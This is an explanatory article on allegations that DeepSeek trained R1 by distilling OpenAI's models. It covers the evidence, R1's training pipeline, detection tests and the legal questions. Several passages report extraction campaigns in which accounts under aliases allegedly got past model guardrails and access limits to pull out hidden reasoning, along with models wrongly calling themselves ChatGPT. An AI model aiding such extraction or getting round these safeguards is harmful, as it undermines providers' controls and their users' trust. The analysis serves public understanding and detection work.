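# The accusation that DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models

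## What did OpenAI and David Sacks allege, and what evidence have the accusers given?

DeepSeek is an artificial-intelligence company in Hangzhou, China. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also founded High-Flyer, the quantitative trading firm that provided DeepSeek's initial money and computers. In December 2024 DeepSeek released the large language model V3. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, an enhanced version of V3 that works through problems in mathematics and logic step by step before answering. Both are open-weight models, so anyone can download their trained parameters and run them. R1 competed with o1, then OpenAI's best-known reasoning model, and DeepSeek said it had needed far less money and hardware. On Monday 27 January the chip maker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, according to Axios' *OpenAI says DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output*. Over the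 next two days David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and then OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later denied doing so deliberately.

### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Companies often do it to their own models, usually to get a small, cheap model that behaves much like a large one. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, cited the 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean that gave the technique its name. In that paper's version, the student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible answer. Customers of a commercial chatbot normally see only the text, so an outside rival has to train the student on that instead.

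Suppose the question is how long a train journey takes if the train leaves at 14:40 and arrives at 17:25. The teacher model outputs that 14:40 to 16:40 is two hours and 16:40 to 17:25 is another 45 minutes, so the journey takes 2 hours 45 minutes. The developer stores the question and answer as a pair. Training then adjusts the student model's parameters to make each word of the teacher's answer slightly more probable, given the question and the preceding words. (Formally, it lowers the sum of −log p over the words of the answer, where p is the probability the student gives each word in that context.) A single pair changes the student very little, but after many thousands it tends to split new problems into steps the way the teacher did.

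Developers can use a teacher model at several stages of training a reasoning model. They start with a base model, which has learned only to predict text and cannot yet answer questions reliably. R1's base model is DeepSeek-V3-Base. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, which another model can write, as in the train journey example above. In reinforcement learning, the model tries its own answers and earns a reward for good ones, such as correct solutions. No teacher has to write answers at this stage, but developers can use a stronger model to judge them and assign the rewards. They can also use a stronger model to separate good training data from bad.

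One model can also come to resemble another without its developer ever having queried the other. People post ChatGPT's answers on the web, and some of those answers end up among the billions of pages that developers collect to train base models. Resemblance between two models is therefore weak evidence of deliberate copying.

OpenAI had its own reasons to worry about copying. It previewed o1 in September 2024 and released the full version that December. Like R1, o1 works through a problem step by step before giving its final answer, producing a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. R1's users can read this trace, but OpenAI hid o1's, which is the part a competitor would most want. Still, Nolan (2025) pointed out in *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’* that the answers o1 did show also proceeded step by step, and might have been enough to help train a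 rival.

To prove the accusation, an accuser has to show that DeepSeek's staff had access to OpenAI's models, collected outputs in bulk, and used those outputs to train R1. OpenAI's account records could establish access and collection, but proving that the outputs were used in training would require DeepSeek's internal data, as Nolan also observed.

### The statements of 28 and 29 January 2025

Sacks spoke first, on Fox News on Tuesday 28 January. Asked about theft of intellectual property, he said it was "possible". *DeepSeek suspected of ripping off OpenAI models* (Bicheno, 2025) quoted his fuller explanation that "the student model asks the parent model a lot of questions" and so learns to "mimic the reasoning process". In the remark that most outlets carried, Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had "distilled the knowledge out of OpenAI's models", and that OpenAI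 was not very happy about it.

Sacks was firm that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models but tentative about whether this was theft. Much of the coverage treated the two claims as one, though a company can distill a model without stealing anything in the legal sense.

OpenAI's own statement, on Wednesday 29 January, was much weaker. Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025) carried the longest version. OpenAI said, "We know that groups in the PRC are actively working" to replicate American models, using methods that include distillation. About DeepSeek, it said only that it was "aware of and reviewing indications that DeepSeek may have inappropriately distilled our models", and it promised to share information as it learned more. "Inappropriately" refers to OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid customers from using its outputs to develop competing models.

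Sacks spoke of substantial evidence, although he held no account records and OpenAI, which did, said it was still reviewing indications of distillation. Nolan took Sacks to mean evidence in OpenAI's possession. If so, Sacks either had heard more in private than OpenAI would say in public or overstated the evidence, and the public record does not settle which. OpenAI declined to give Nolan any details, and Sacks gave none on air. OpenAI had also told the *Financial Times* that it had seen evidence of distillation. Bicheno noted that this comment was anonymous and unsupported, and that Sacks, a technology investor as well as an official, was far from neutral.

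Neither OpenAI nor Sacks identified an account, a date, an amount of data or a suspicious output. OpenAI did not say which DeepSeek model it meant, and rumours of distillation had been circulating since V3 was released in December. Taken at face value, the January statements show only that OpenAI suspected distillation and was investigating.

### Microsoft's investigation

Something more concrete lay behind the suspicion. Bloomberg reported at the time that OpenAI and Microsoft, its partner, were investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained OpenAI's data without authorization. According to Just Security, a site on law and security policy, Microsoft's researchers had seen people with alleged ties to DeepSeek taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's API in 2024. (An API is the interface through which a customer's software, rather than a person typing, sends questions to a model and receives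 the answers.)

If true, this would show that the people involved accessed and collected data from OpenAI before R1 came out, so the timing fits. It would not show what happened to the data afterward. The identification also depends on the unstated grounds for linking those people to DeepSeek. OpenAI and Microsoft could check both points against their own logs. Microsoft did not immediately answer Nolan's request for comment, and neither company published its findings at the time.

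Later accounts have made the allegations sound more certain than they were. In *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, Jack Burnham wrote that both OpenAI and Microsoft had claimed shortly after R1's launch that the model was partly trained on ChatGPT. But OpenAI hedged its January statement with "may have", and the January reports quoted no such claim from Microsoft.

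### What OpenAI told Congress in 2025

The fullest account of the evidence about R1 itself came three months later, on 16 April 2025, when the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), a bipartisan committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, published an investigation of DeepSeek. In its summary, the committee called it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used "unlawful model distillation techniques" and had stolen from leading American models. The committee was more careful in the body of the report. It kept "highly likely", but titled the relevant chapter "Potential Unauthorized Distillation" and described breaches of American companies' terms of service, which is a narrower claim than unlawfulness.

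The committee based its finding on meetings with leaders of the American industry, who told it they had "high confidence" in the charge. The report's most specific allegation, which seems to have come from those meetings, is that DeepSeek personnel used aliases, bought dozens of accounts, and paid through international banking channels that concealed who they were. This is evidence of access, and the concealment, if it happened, suggests that the buyers knew OpenAI or another supplier would have refused them. But the accounts alone don't show that DeepSeek trained on a competitor's output, because AI companies also measure their own systems against competitors' models, and their programmers may simply want help with code.

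OpenAI also supplied a written statement, which went well beyond what it had told the press in January. It said it had found in a review that "DeepSeek employees circumvented guardrails in OpenAI's models to extract reasoning outputs", and added that such outputs "can be used" for distillation. According to the statement, DeepSeek employees also used OpenAI's models "to grade model responses and filter and transform training data", and R1 showed "reasoning structures and phrase patterns that align with the behavior of OpenAI's models".

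These claims would prove different things. The extraction of reasoning outputs, if it happened, would show that DeepSeek collected the very material OpenAI was trying to keep hidden. OpenAI did not write that this material went into R1; "can be used" describes only a possibility. The claim about grading and filtering comes closer to training, because people grade a model's answers or clean training data only when building or testing a model. But in the passage the committee printed, OpenAI did not say which of DeepSeek's models that work was for. Only the remark about phrase patterns concerns R1 directly, and it relies on a resemblance that R1 may have picked up from OpenAI's phrasing on the web. OpenAI also thought it likely that DeepSeek had used leading open-source models to make synthetic data, and those models may already have had some of the habits of OpenAI's models.

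OpenAI also told the committee that DeepSeek, not an American laboratory, was the first company to deploy a model replicating OpenAI's o-series of reasoning models. DeepSeek's speed is suggestive, but either copying or good engineering could explain it.

Very few people can check these claims. The committee's footnote places OpenAI's letter "on file with the Select Committee", so its members and staff can read it in full but the public cannot. CyberScoop's *House investigation into DeepSeek teases out funding, security realities* attributed the letter to an unnamed OpenAI executive. As far as the report discloses, even the committee had only OpenAI's description of its records. The resemblance claim looks like the easiest to test, since anyone can run R1, but outsiders can compare R1's outputs only with the public outputs of OpenAI's models, because only OpenAI holds o1's hidden traces. A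 court could in principle order both companies to produce what they have.

OpenAI's letter still deserves more weight than a press statement, because knowingly lying to a congressional investigation is a crime in the United States and OpenAI could verify its claims about its own customers' accounts. The committee's "highly likely" finding adds less, because it relies on claims from DeepSeek's competitors, including OpenAI, and so is hardly independent.

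### The memo of February 2026

OpenAI wrote to the same committee again on 12 February 2026. Mahmood's testimony for the America First Policy Institute, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (2026), gave the memo's title as *Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI*. This time the public could examine the accusation because, as FDD noted, OpenAI had released the memo.

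In the memo, OpenAI mainly accused DeepSeek of continuing to "free-ride" on what American laboratories, including OpenAI itself, had built. According to passages quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* (2026), OpenAI had "observed accounts associated with DeepSeek employees" working on ways around its access restrictions, using intermediaries that disguised where the requests came from. OpenAI also said it knew that DeepSeek employees had written code to "obtain outputs for distillation in programmatic ways", meaning automatically and in quantity. A Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times added that OpenAI pointed to networks of unauthorized resellers of its services. Mahmood quoted the memo on "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" and reported OpenAI's claim that the practice had moved on from collecting answers to using OpenAI's models to filter data and stand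 in for human feedback. OpenAI also named others, including several large Chinese developers, some university laboratories and, occasionally, actors in Russia.

The memo contains OpenAI's strongest statement about DeepSeek's access to its models and collection of their outputs. It linked the accounts to DeepSeek employees, whereas Microsoft's researchers had reportedly spoken only of people with alleged ties to the company. It also said the purpose was distillation, whereas in 2025 OpenAI had described what outputs could be used for. The quoted sentences do not explain how OpenAI knew what code DeepSeek's staff had written. OpenAI could check the account records, and perhaps the resellers and intermediaries that carried the traffic could too, but a reader of the memo can check only what OpenAI alleged.

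Bloomberg's reporters understood the extraction described in the memo to be for training "the next generation" of R1. By February 2026 R1 was more than a year old, and OpenAI described the conduct as ongoing and the methods as new. Such conduct is evidence about R1 mainly because a company that engages in it in 2025 and 2026 is more likely to have done so in 2024. That inference is reasonable but limited, because OpenAI's defences, its models and DeepSeek's needs had all changed in the meantime.

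John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the committee, treated the accusation as settled, though the committee had only called it highly likely. He responded that Chinese companies would go on exploiting American models "just like when they ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek". Mahmood told the committee in April 2026 that "independent reporting" had corroborated its finding on R1, and cited two press articles from 29 January 2025. One of them, Nolan's, repeats Sacks's original accusation instead of corroborating it independently. It also says that OpenAI refused to elaborate and that proof would be difficult.

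Mahmood also estimated that the original collection probably involved "a few accounts" and "a few thousand data samples". The footnote cites DeepSeek's own R1 paper rather than any logs, so the estimate is an inference about how much data DeepSeek would have needed. "A few accounts" does not fit well with the dozens in the committee's report.

DeepSeek and High-Flyer did not immediately respond to Reuters about the memo. OpenAI declined to comment further, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*, which was sourced from Bloomberg.

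### Later allegations about other models and other victims

On 23 February, eleven days after OpenAI's memo, Anthropic published *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract the capabilities of its Claude models. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges in all: over 13 million by MiniMax, over 3.4 million by Moonshot AI, and over 150,000, or about one per cent, by DeepSeek.

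Anthropic described that one per cent in more detail than OpenAI has published about DeepSeek. It said the accounts sent synchronized traffic with identical patterns and shared payment methods. Some prompts asked Claude to write out the step-by-step reasoning behind a completed answer, which produces reasoning traces for a student model to imitate. Others had Claude grade answers against a rubric, so that it served as the reward model in reinforcement learning. Others asked for inoffensive versions of politically sensitive questions, which Anthropic thought were probably used to train DeepSeek's models to steer away from subjects that China censors. Anthropic wrote that it had used data attached to the requests to trace the accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms.

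If Anthropic is right, DeepSeek had access to Claude and collected its outputs in a form that makes little sense except for training. The mixture of reasoning and grading is also close to what OpenAI had described to Congress a year earlier, which gives OpenAI's account some support. But Anthropic's evidence concerns Claude rather than OpenAI's models, and Anthropic gave no dates for the DeepSeek campaign and named no DeepSeek model that resulted from it. Anthropic said it was publishing "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome", but it published only totals and descriptions. It shared the technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities, who are therefore better placed than the public to test the claim.

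Just Security concluded from the disclosures of February 2026 that China's apparent gains in efficiency "did not rest on engineering alone". That may well be true of the 2026 models, but showing that it was true of R1 requires evidence from 2024, and the disclosures contain little.

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI made a new accusation, this time against Moonshot. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an effort, first visible in early July, to extract the protected reasoning of its models. OpenAI wrote that the operators had manipulated the models into revealing the reasoning, without breaking its encryption or accessing stored conversations. *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* (Downing, 2026) reported 16,000 extraction requests across 4,000 accounts. OpenAI called the activity "consistent with adversarial distillation",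 which leaves open whether anyone had yet trained a model on the results. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) described the accusation more bluntly, as a claim that Moonshot had distilled on a wide scale to improve its own models. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, wrote that OpenAI had offered no hard evidence of the link to Moonshot, much as reporters had written about the DeepSeek accusation twenty months earlier.

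OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026. At the end of October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on Astra's outputs to train their latest models, citing people with direct knowledge of the matter. Reuters' *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026) identified these models as DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash 1017, released on 17 October, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Unlike the earlier allegations, this one concerns training itself and a named DeepSeek model. Its sources are anonymous, and only DeepSeek could confirm it from the training data. Astra also came out more than nineteen months after R1, so it played no part in training R1, the model Sacks and OpenAI were talking about.

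## Do DeepSeek's papers and outside tests show that R1 learned from OpenAI's models?

DeepSeek has published R1's parameters and a long account of how it trained the model, but not the training data, so outsiders have to judge the accusation from that account and from R1's outputs. R1 very probably learned something from OpenAI's models, because DeepSeek says the web pages used to train its base model contained many answers written by those models. Neither DeepSeek's paper nor any outside test has settled whether the company also distilled them on purpose. The test that most directly implicates OpenAI's o1 dates from July 2026, and the researchers who ran it call their result preliminary.

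### R1's training, stage by stage

The most detailed source is DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which the company revised for publication in *Nature* that September. Training began with V3-Base, a model that had learned to predict text from 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). DeepSeek first applied reinforcement learning to V3-Base without any example answers and called the result R1-Zero.

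For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. A program checked them, by comparing a mathematical result with a reference answer or by running code against test cases, and gave each right answer a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0. (A second reward, of equal weight, encouraged the required format.) DeepSeek then scored each answer against the rest of its group, where r is the answer's own reward:

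A = (r − the group's mean reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the model more likely to produce the words in answers with positive scores and less likely to produce the words in answers with negative scores. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

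This procedure does not require another company's model. But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and trained R1 in four further stages.

| Stage | What DeepSeek describes | AIME 2024 score afterwards | Where OpenAI's outputs could have entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3-Base | Text prediction on web pages and e-books | 15.6% | OpenAI models' answers on the web |
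| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on V3-Base | 77.9% | V3-Base; questions and reference answers |
| R1: cold start | Fine-tuning V3-Base on thousands of rewritten R1-Zero traces | 59.0% | The unnamed model that rewrote traces |
| R1: first reinforcement learning | Rewards for correct answers and for keeping to one language | 74.0% | Questions and reference answers |
| R1: large fine-tuning set | About 800,000 examples | 78.1% | Data reused from V3; the model that judged some answers |
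| R1: final reinforcement learning | Rewards for correctness, helpfulness and harmlessness | 79.8% | The model whose judgements trained the reward model |

The cold-start examples began as R1-Zero's own reasoning traces. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style. DeepSeek then gave these to "an LLM" as examples for rewriting more traces, and people checked the results. DeepSeek did not name the LLM, but it wrote that it used V3 to refine the traces, so V3 may have done the rewriting too. Rewriting traces is a way of transforming training data, and OpenAI told Congress in 2025 that DeepSeek employees had used its models for that purpose.

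The source of these examples matters because a few thousand of them raised V3-Base's score from 15.6 to 59.0 per cent. DeepSeek says R1-Zero produced the reasoning and the rewriting model changed only the style. That is believable, since R1-Zero already scored 77.9 per cent and could supply plenty of correct reasoning. The finished R1 scored only 1.9 points higher.

About 600,000 of the 800,000 later examples were reasoning traces that an intermediate version of R1 had produced and DeepSeek had filtered for correct answers. The other 200,000 or so covered tasks such as writing, translating, answering factual questions and describing the model itself. Some of these came from V3's fine-tuning data, so any OpenAI outputs in that data could have passed into R1.

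OpenAI also alleged that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's models for grading. DeepSeek says V3 graded the reasoning answers that a simple program could not check, as well as the 66,000 pairs of answers used to train its reward model for helpfulness. Examining R1's parameters cannot confirm this, but examining DeepSeek's internal records might.

### DeepSeek's denial and incidental exposure

DeepSeek replied to the accusation in an appendix to the revised paper. It wrote that V3-Base was trained only on plain web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data (text that models produce for training). But it said some of the pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", and that the base model might have learned from these indirectly. It added that it "did not intentionally include" OpenAI's synthetic data in the cooldown, the last part of the base model's training.

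DeepSeek's researchers told *Nature*'s referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025). Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called the rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, could not be completely sure that R1 had not trained on OpenAI's examples, but based on other labs' replications, he thought DeepSeek's training method probably worked well enough without them.

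DeepSeek's denial in the appendix covers only the base model, and its reported statement to the referees covers only reasoning examples. Neither rules out that the other fine-tuning data R1 took over from V3 included OpenAI outputs, or that DeepSeek used OpenAI's models for the grading and rewriting. DeepSeek's description of the later stages contradicts some of these possibilities, but readers have to take that description on trust.

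A researcher who had published a formal critique of the *Nature* paper complained of opaque training data and poor reproducibility in the essay *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover*. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* (2025) quotes DeepSeek's disclosure that it obtains proprietary datasets from outside suppliers under signed agreements. Those datasets could contain OpenAI outputs even if nobody at DeepSeek ever queried an OpenAI model.

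A model that picks up OpenAI models' answers from web pages can show similar traces to one deliberately trained on answers collected through an OpenAI account. The training step is the same in both cases, and the source of an answer can't be recovered from the model's parameters.

A close match between R1's reasoning and o1's hidden reasoning traces would be stronger evidence, because it would be hard to explain by incidental exposure. OpenAI never published those traces, so few, if any, could have appeared on web pages. Even o1's visible answers had little time to spread across the web and into V3's training data, since V3 came out only about three months after OpenAI previewed o1. ChatGPT's answers, by contrast, had been accumulating online for two years. Only OpenAI can compare R1's reasoning with o1's hidden traces.

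### Did DeepSeek need o1?

To show that R1 did not learn from OpenAI's models, DeepSeek repeated its reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small base model that the Chinese company Alibaba released before o1 existed. The resulting model scored 22.3 per cent on AIME 2024 and 18.1 per cent on AIME 2025. Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version of the base model scored 7.9 and 4.6 per cent. The base model cannot have memorized the 2025 problems, because Alibaba released it before they were written.

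This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can improve reasoning without o1's traces. It does not show how DeepSeek made R1, and it does not rule out influence from OpenAI's older models, whose answers were already on the web when Alibaba trained Qwen2-Math.

Another of DeepSeek's experiments shows why a developer might want to copy a stronger model anyway. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 47.0 per cent on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning alone, while a model of the same size fine-tuned on R1's outputs scored 72.6 per cent. The advantage of distillation may be smaller for a model as large as V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and reached 77.9 per cent by reinforcement learning alone.

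The 32-billion-parameter model also had R1's full reasoning traces to learn from, whereas o1 kept its full reasoning hidden from customers. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports how much text could be obtained from each model on one set of reasoning problems. o1's output averaged 840 words, while R1's averaged 5,086, of which only 284 were the final answer.

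OpenAI alleges that DeepSeek's employees defeated its safeguards. Even without doing that, someone copying o1 could train a model on its visible answers and summaries, or use its final results as reference answers in reinforcement learning.

### Why DeepSeek's models have claimed to be ChatGPT

After V3's release, users noticed that it sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) reproduces one such answer, from a copy of V3 on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The researchers also found that V3's and GPT-4o's responses were harder than most models' to distinguish from those of other models. Distillation could explain both observations, but so could web pages on which an assistant introduces itself as ChatGPT.

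In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to measure distillation with prompts designed to make a model contradict its own identity. A program started from 50 such prompts and repeatedly rewrote the ones that worked best, and GPT-4o-mini judged the replies. Under the strict criterion, which counts only replies that falsely claim another known identity, V3 failed 25 per cent of the time and R1 29 per cent. Without the prompts that contained identity keywords, the rates dropped to 7 and 5 per cent.

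Lee and colleagues' own comparisons make it hard to treat these figures as proof of distillation. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B also scored about 29 per cent on the strict criterion, and its instruction-tuned version scored 8 per cent. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, the scores were 21 per cent and zero. Further training evidently removes much of the confusion, so a high score may mean only that a developer spent little effort teaching the model its name. The researchers suggest that R1 scored much like V3 because DeepSeek did little additional training on identity.

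The researchers also had a model rate how closely other models' answers resembled GPT-4o's, from 1 to 5. V3 scored 4.10, between Microsoft's Phi-4 (4.05) and Qwen2.5-72B (4.14), while Llama 3.1 70B scored 3.63. To validate the measure, they fine-tuned a small Qwen model on the evaluation data for three passes, and its similarity score rose with each pass. This shows that training on similar answers raises the score, but not that every high score comes from such training. A plain count of shared word pairs gave nearly the same result for V3 (0.220) and Llama (0.213).

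A newer DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash, also misidentifies itself. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, found that it called itself ChatGPT in 64 per cent of new conversations. All the models given operator instructions to claim another identity did so. Tian concluded that such self-reports are useless for establishing which model is answering. They are even weaker evidence of how DeepSeek trained R1, which Tian did not test.

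### Comparisons of writing style

Copyleaks, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported in March 2025 that its classifiers attributed about three quarters of R1's sampled texts to OpenAI. Copyleaks had a commercial interest in showing that its software could settle the question. Such a classifier also only finds the closest match among the model families it was trained to recognize, which doesn't show how the resemblance arose.

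Later research supports the idea that style can carry over from teacher to student. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, found that stylistic fingerprints remained detectable in distilled models and could be used to tell apart lightly adapted versions of the same base model. But Tian found that a model continuing a conversation begun by another model also drifted towards the first model's style, without any training. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took over from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, a classifier's success at spotting the switch fell from 97 to 72 per cent.

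*A Comparison of DeepSeek and Other LLMs* (2025), which measures similarity differently, reports that DeepSeek's outputs were closest to those of Gemini and Claude, not GPT, on tasks where models had to classify short pieces of text. This is weak evidence that DeepSeek did not distill OpenAI's models. Claude and DeepSeek also made the fewest errors, and two accurate models will often agree because both are right.

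### Statistical tests for distillation

Rawat and colleagues ran the most direct test of R1. A student model assigns higher probability to text like its teacher's. But some text is easy for any model to predict, so they took the log-probability that the student gives a text and subtracted the log-probability that an earlier, related model gives it. The candidate whose text shows the largest increase is the most likely teacher.

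This method almost always picked the right teacher from four candidates when tested on 19 models that the researchers had distilled themselves. It also picked R1 from ten candidates for all seven publicly known models trained on R1's outputs.

Deciding whether any distillation took place at all is harder. A threshold tuned on the researchers' own models classified 85.5 per cent of those cases correctly, but only 53.6 per cent when applied unchanged to the seven public models. Recalibrating on models with the same teacher raised accuracy on the public models to 92.9 per cent, with no false positives. In the researchers' own experiments, accuracy was 60.5 per cent when the calibration left out the teacher in question, and the test named another model as the teacher in 5 of 19 cases when the true teacher was removed from the list. When the method was given only R1's final answers, without its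 reasoning traces, it failed to identify R1 as the teacher of any of its students.

These conditions are bad for testing R1 against o1, because nobody outside OpenAI has o1's full reasoning traces. Even so, o1 ranked near the top of the candidates for R1's teacher, alongside QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model Alibaba released in November 2024. This part of the study compared R1 with DeepSeek-MoE-16B, an older and much smaller DeepSeek model.

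The researchers also looked for a pattern they had found in o1 and its successor o3, an unusually frequent use of characters outside the basic English set, such as typographic bullets. They showed models o1's text with those characters intact and with each replaced by a code. A model that has learned this pattern should favour the intact version more than its predecessor did. Four small models deliberately trained on o1's visible output showed gaps between 0.057 and 0.073, while the largest gap among models not expected to have learned from o1 was 0.037. R1's gap was 0.937, far too large to be chance.

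R1's gap is about 13 times as large as that of any model known to have trained on o1, which is a reason to doubt the measurement as well as to suspect DeepSeek. The choice of comparison model may be one cause. The researchers compared each control with a fairly close relative, but they compared R1 with DeepSeek-MoE-16B, a distant relative that differs from it in many ways besides any distillation. They saw a similar effect with OpenAI's own open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, whose gap was 0.32 relative to its smaller sibling and 0.83 relative to GPT-2 XL, a far older model. However, the sibling may share the habit, which would also narrow the gap. Comparing the controls with equally distant predecessors would show how much of R1's gap comes from the choice of comparison model.

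Rawat and colleagues describe their results on R1 as "a preliminary exploration". They had validated the method only for a single teacher model used in the last stage of fine-tuning. They did not know which model it would identify if one had written the training text and another had rewritten it, as DeepSeek says happened with the cold-start data. One of the six authors works at OpenAI, which also gave money for the research. But the code and R1's parameters are public, so sceptics can repeat the test with better controls. For now, the results give some support to the suspicion that R1 learned from o1 in particular, directly or indirectly.

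Tests with stronger statistical guarantees require evidence that outsiders lack. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) devised a test that strictly limits false positives. However, it is designed to detect models built directly from another model, or text that such models produced, and it requires the order in which the original developer presented its training data. They also found that independently developed models with similar training data can behave more alike than a model and its true derivative. This is a reason not to read too much into R1's resemblance to ChatGPT, though they did not test R1.

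Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, wrote that companies making such accusations "lack statistically grounded methods" to support them. They propose marking the teacher model's outputs in advance. A secret key divides the vocabulary at each step, and the teacher slightly favours words from one part. A student model trained on enough of the text picks up the same preference, which the owner of the key can test for. Xu and colleagues did not test R1 either, and a developer cannot add such a mark to answers it has already given out. OpenAI has not said that its models' outputs carried one in 2024.

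## Would it have been unlawful or unfair, given how OpenAI gathered its own data?

If DeepSeek learned from OpenAI's models only through ChatGPT answers that other people had posted online, it probably did nothing that OpenAI could sue over. If its staff opened OpenAI accounts and trained R1 on the answers, they probably broke OpenAI's terms of use. If they also used false identities to get past a block, they may have broken a federal computer-crime law. OpenAI appears never to have asked a court to decide. Fairness is a separate question, because OpenAI trained its own models on other people's writing, mostly without asking.

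### Breach of OpenAI's terms of use

Under the most important clause in OpenAI's terms, quoted in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024), customers may not "use output from the Services to develop models that compete with OpenAI". To win a claim for breach of it, OpenAI would have to prove that DeepSeek, or someone acting for it, agreed to the terms, broke them and caused a loss. The clause would also cover using an OpenAI model to grade another model's answers, as OpenAI told Congress DeepSeek's employees did, because the grades are outputs too. Sending questions automatically and in bulk is less clearly a breach, because the 2023 terms banned automated extraction "except as permitted through the API", and APIs are designed for automated use.

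A contract binds only the people who agree to it. Henderson and Lemley point out that users can post a model's answers online, and a competitor who finds them there has not made any promise to OpenAI. The incidental exposure that DeepSeek admits to therefore does not breach a contract. DeepSeek also would not necessarily be liable for OpenAI outputs in a dataset it bought, though the supplier might be.

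Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, doubt that courts would enforce the clause even against a customer who had agreed to it. Contract law in the United States is mostly state law, and the federal Copyright Act overrides, or preempts, state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. They argue that OpenAI probably has no copyright in its models' outputs, so a contract controlling the reuse of those outputs would create a private right that Congress chose not to grant.

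Two cases support Henderson and Lemley. In *Genius v. Google* (2022), Genius, a website that transcribes song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of the site's terms. Genius did not own the lyrics, and a federal appeals court in New York rejected the claim as an attempt to control copying by contract. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a California judge, William Alsup, rejected claims by X, formerly Twitter, against a company that scraped and sold public posts. Alsup wrote that X would "entrench its own private copyright system". Henderson and Lemley add that a ban on competition between rivals may violate antitrust law.

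OpenAI could reasonably reply that X was trying to control posts anyone could see, whereas DeepSeek's staff would have had to open accounts and accept the terms. Alsup said he was not concerned with "an arm's length contract between two sophisticated parties", though that exception fits OpenAI's terms imperfectly because they are a standard form that customers rarely negotiate. Many courts also still follow *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), which held that a simple contract between two parties is not equivalent to copyright. Henderson and Lemley concede that such courts might enforce some AI companies' terms against users who had agreed to them. OpenAI's clause also leaves customers free to compete by other means, which weakens the antitrust objection.

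The contract claim is therefore arguable, and its chances would depend heavily on the court. Even if OpenAI won, damages would be hard to prove, because it would have to show how much business it lost because of the outputs DeepSeek took rather than DeepSeek's own engineering.

### Copyright, trade secrets and computer access

A copyright claim looks much weaker. OpenAI would have to prove that it owned the copyright in the answers and that DeepSeek copied them. American copyright requires a human author, as the US Copyright Office reaffirmed on 29 January 2025. Winston & Strawn's *Is AI Distillation By DeepSeek IP Theft?* (2025) also quotes OpenAI's terms, which assign to the customer "all our right, title, and interest, if any, in and to Output". Any copyright in the answers DeepSeek allegedly collected would therefore belong to the customer who requested them.

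To win a trade-secret claim, OpenAI would have to identify information that it took reasonable steps to keep secret, and prove that DeepSeek acquired it by improper means. Answers sent to paying customers are hardly secret, and the law permits reverse engineering, in which a competitor buys a product and studies how it works. LawAI, a legal research institute, says that distillation, as the AI companies describe it, is "very unlikely to support a successful trade secret claim".

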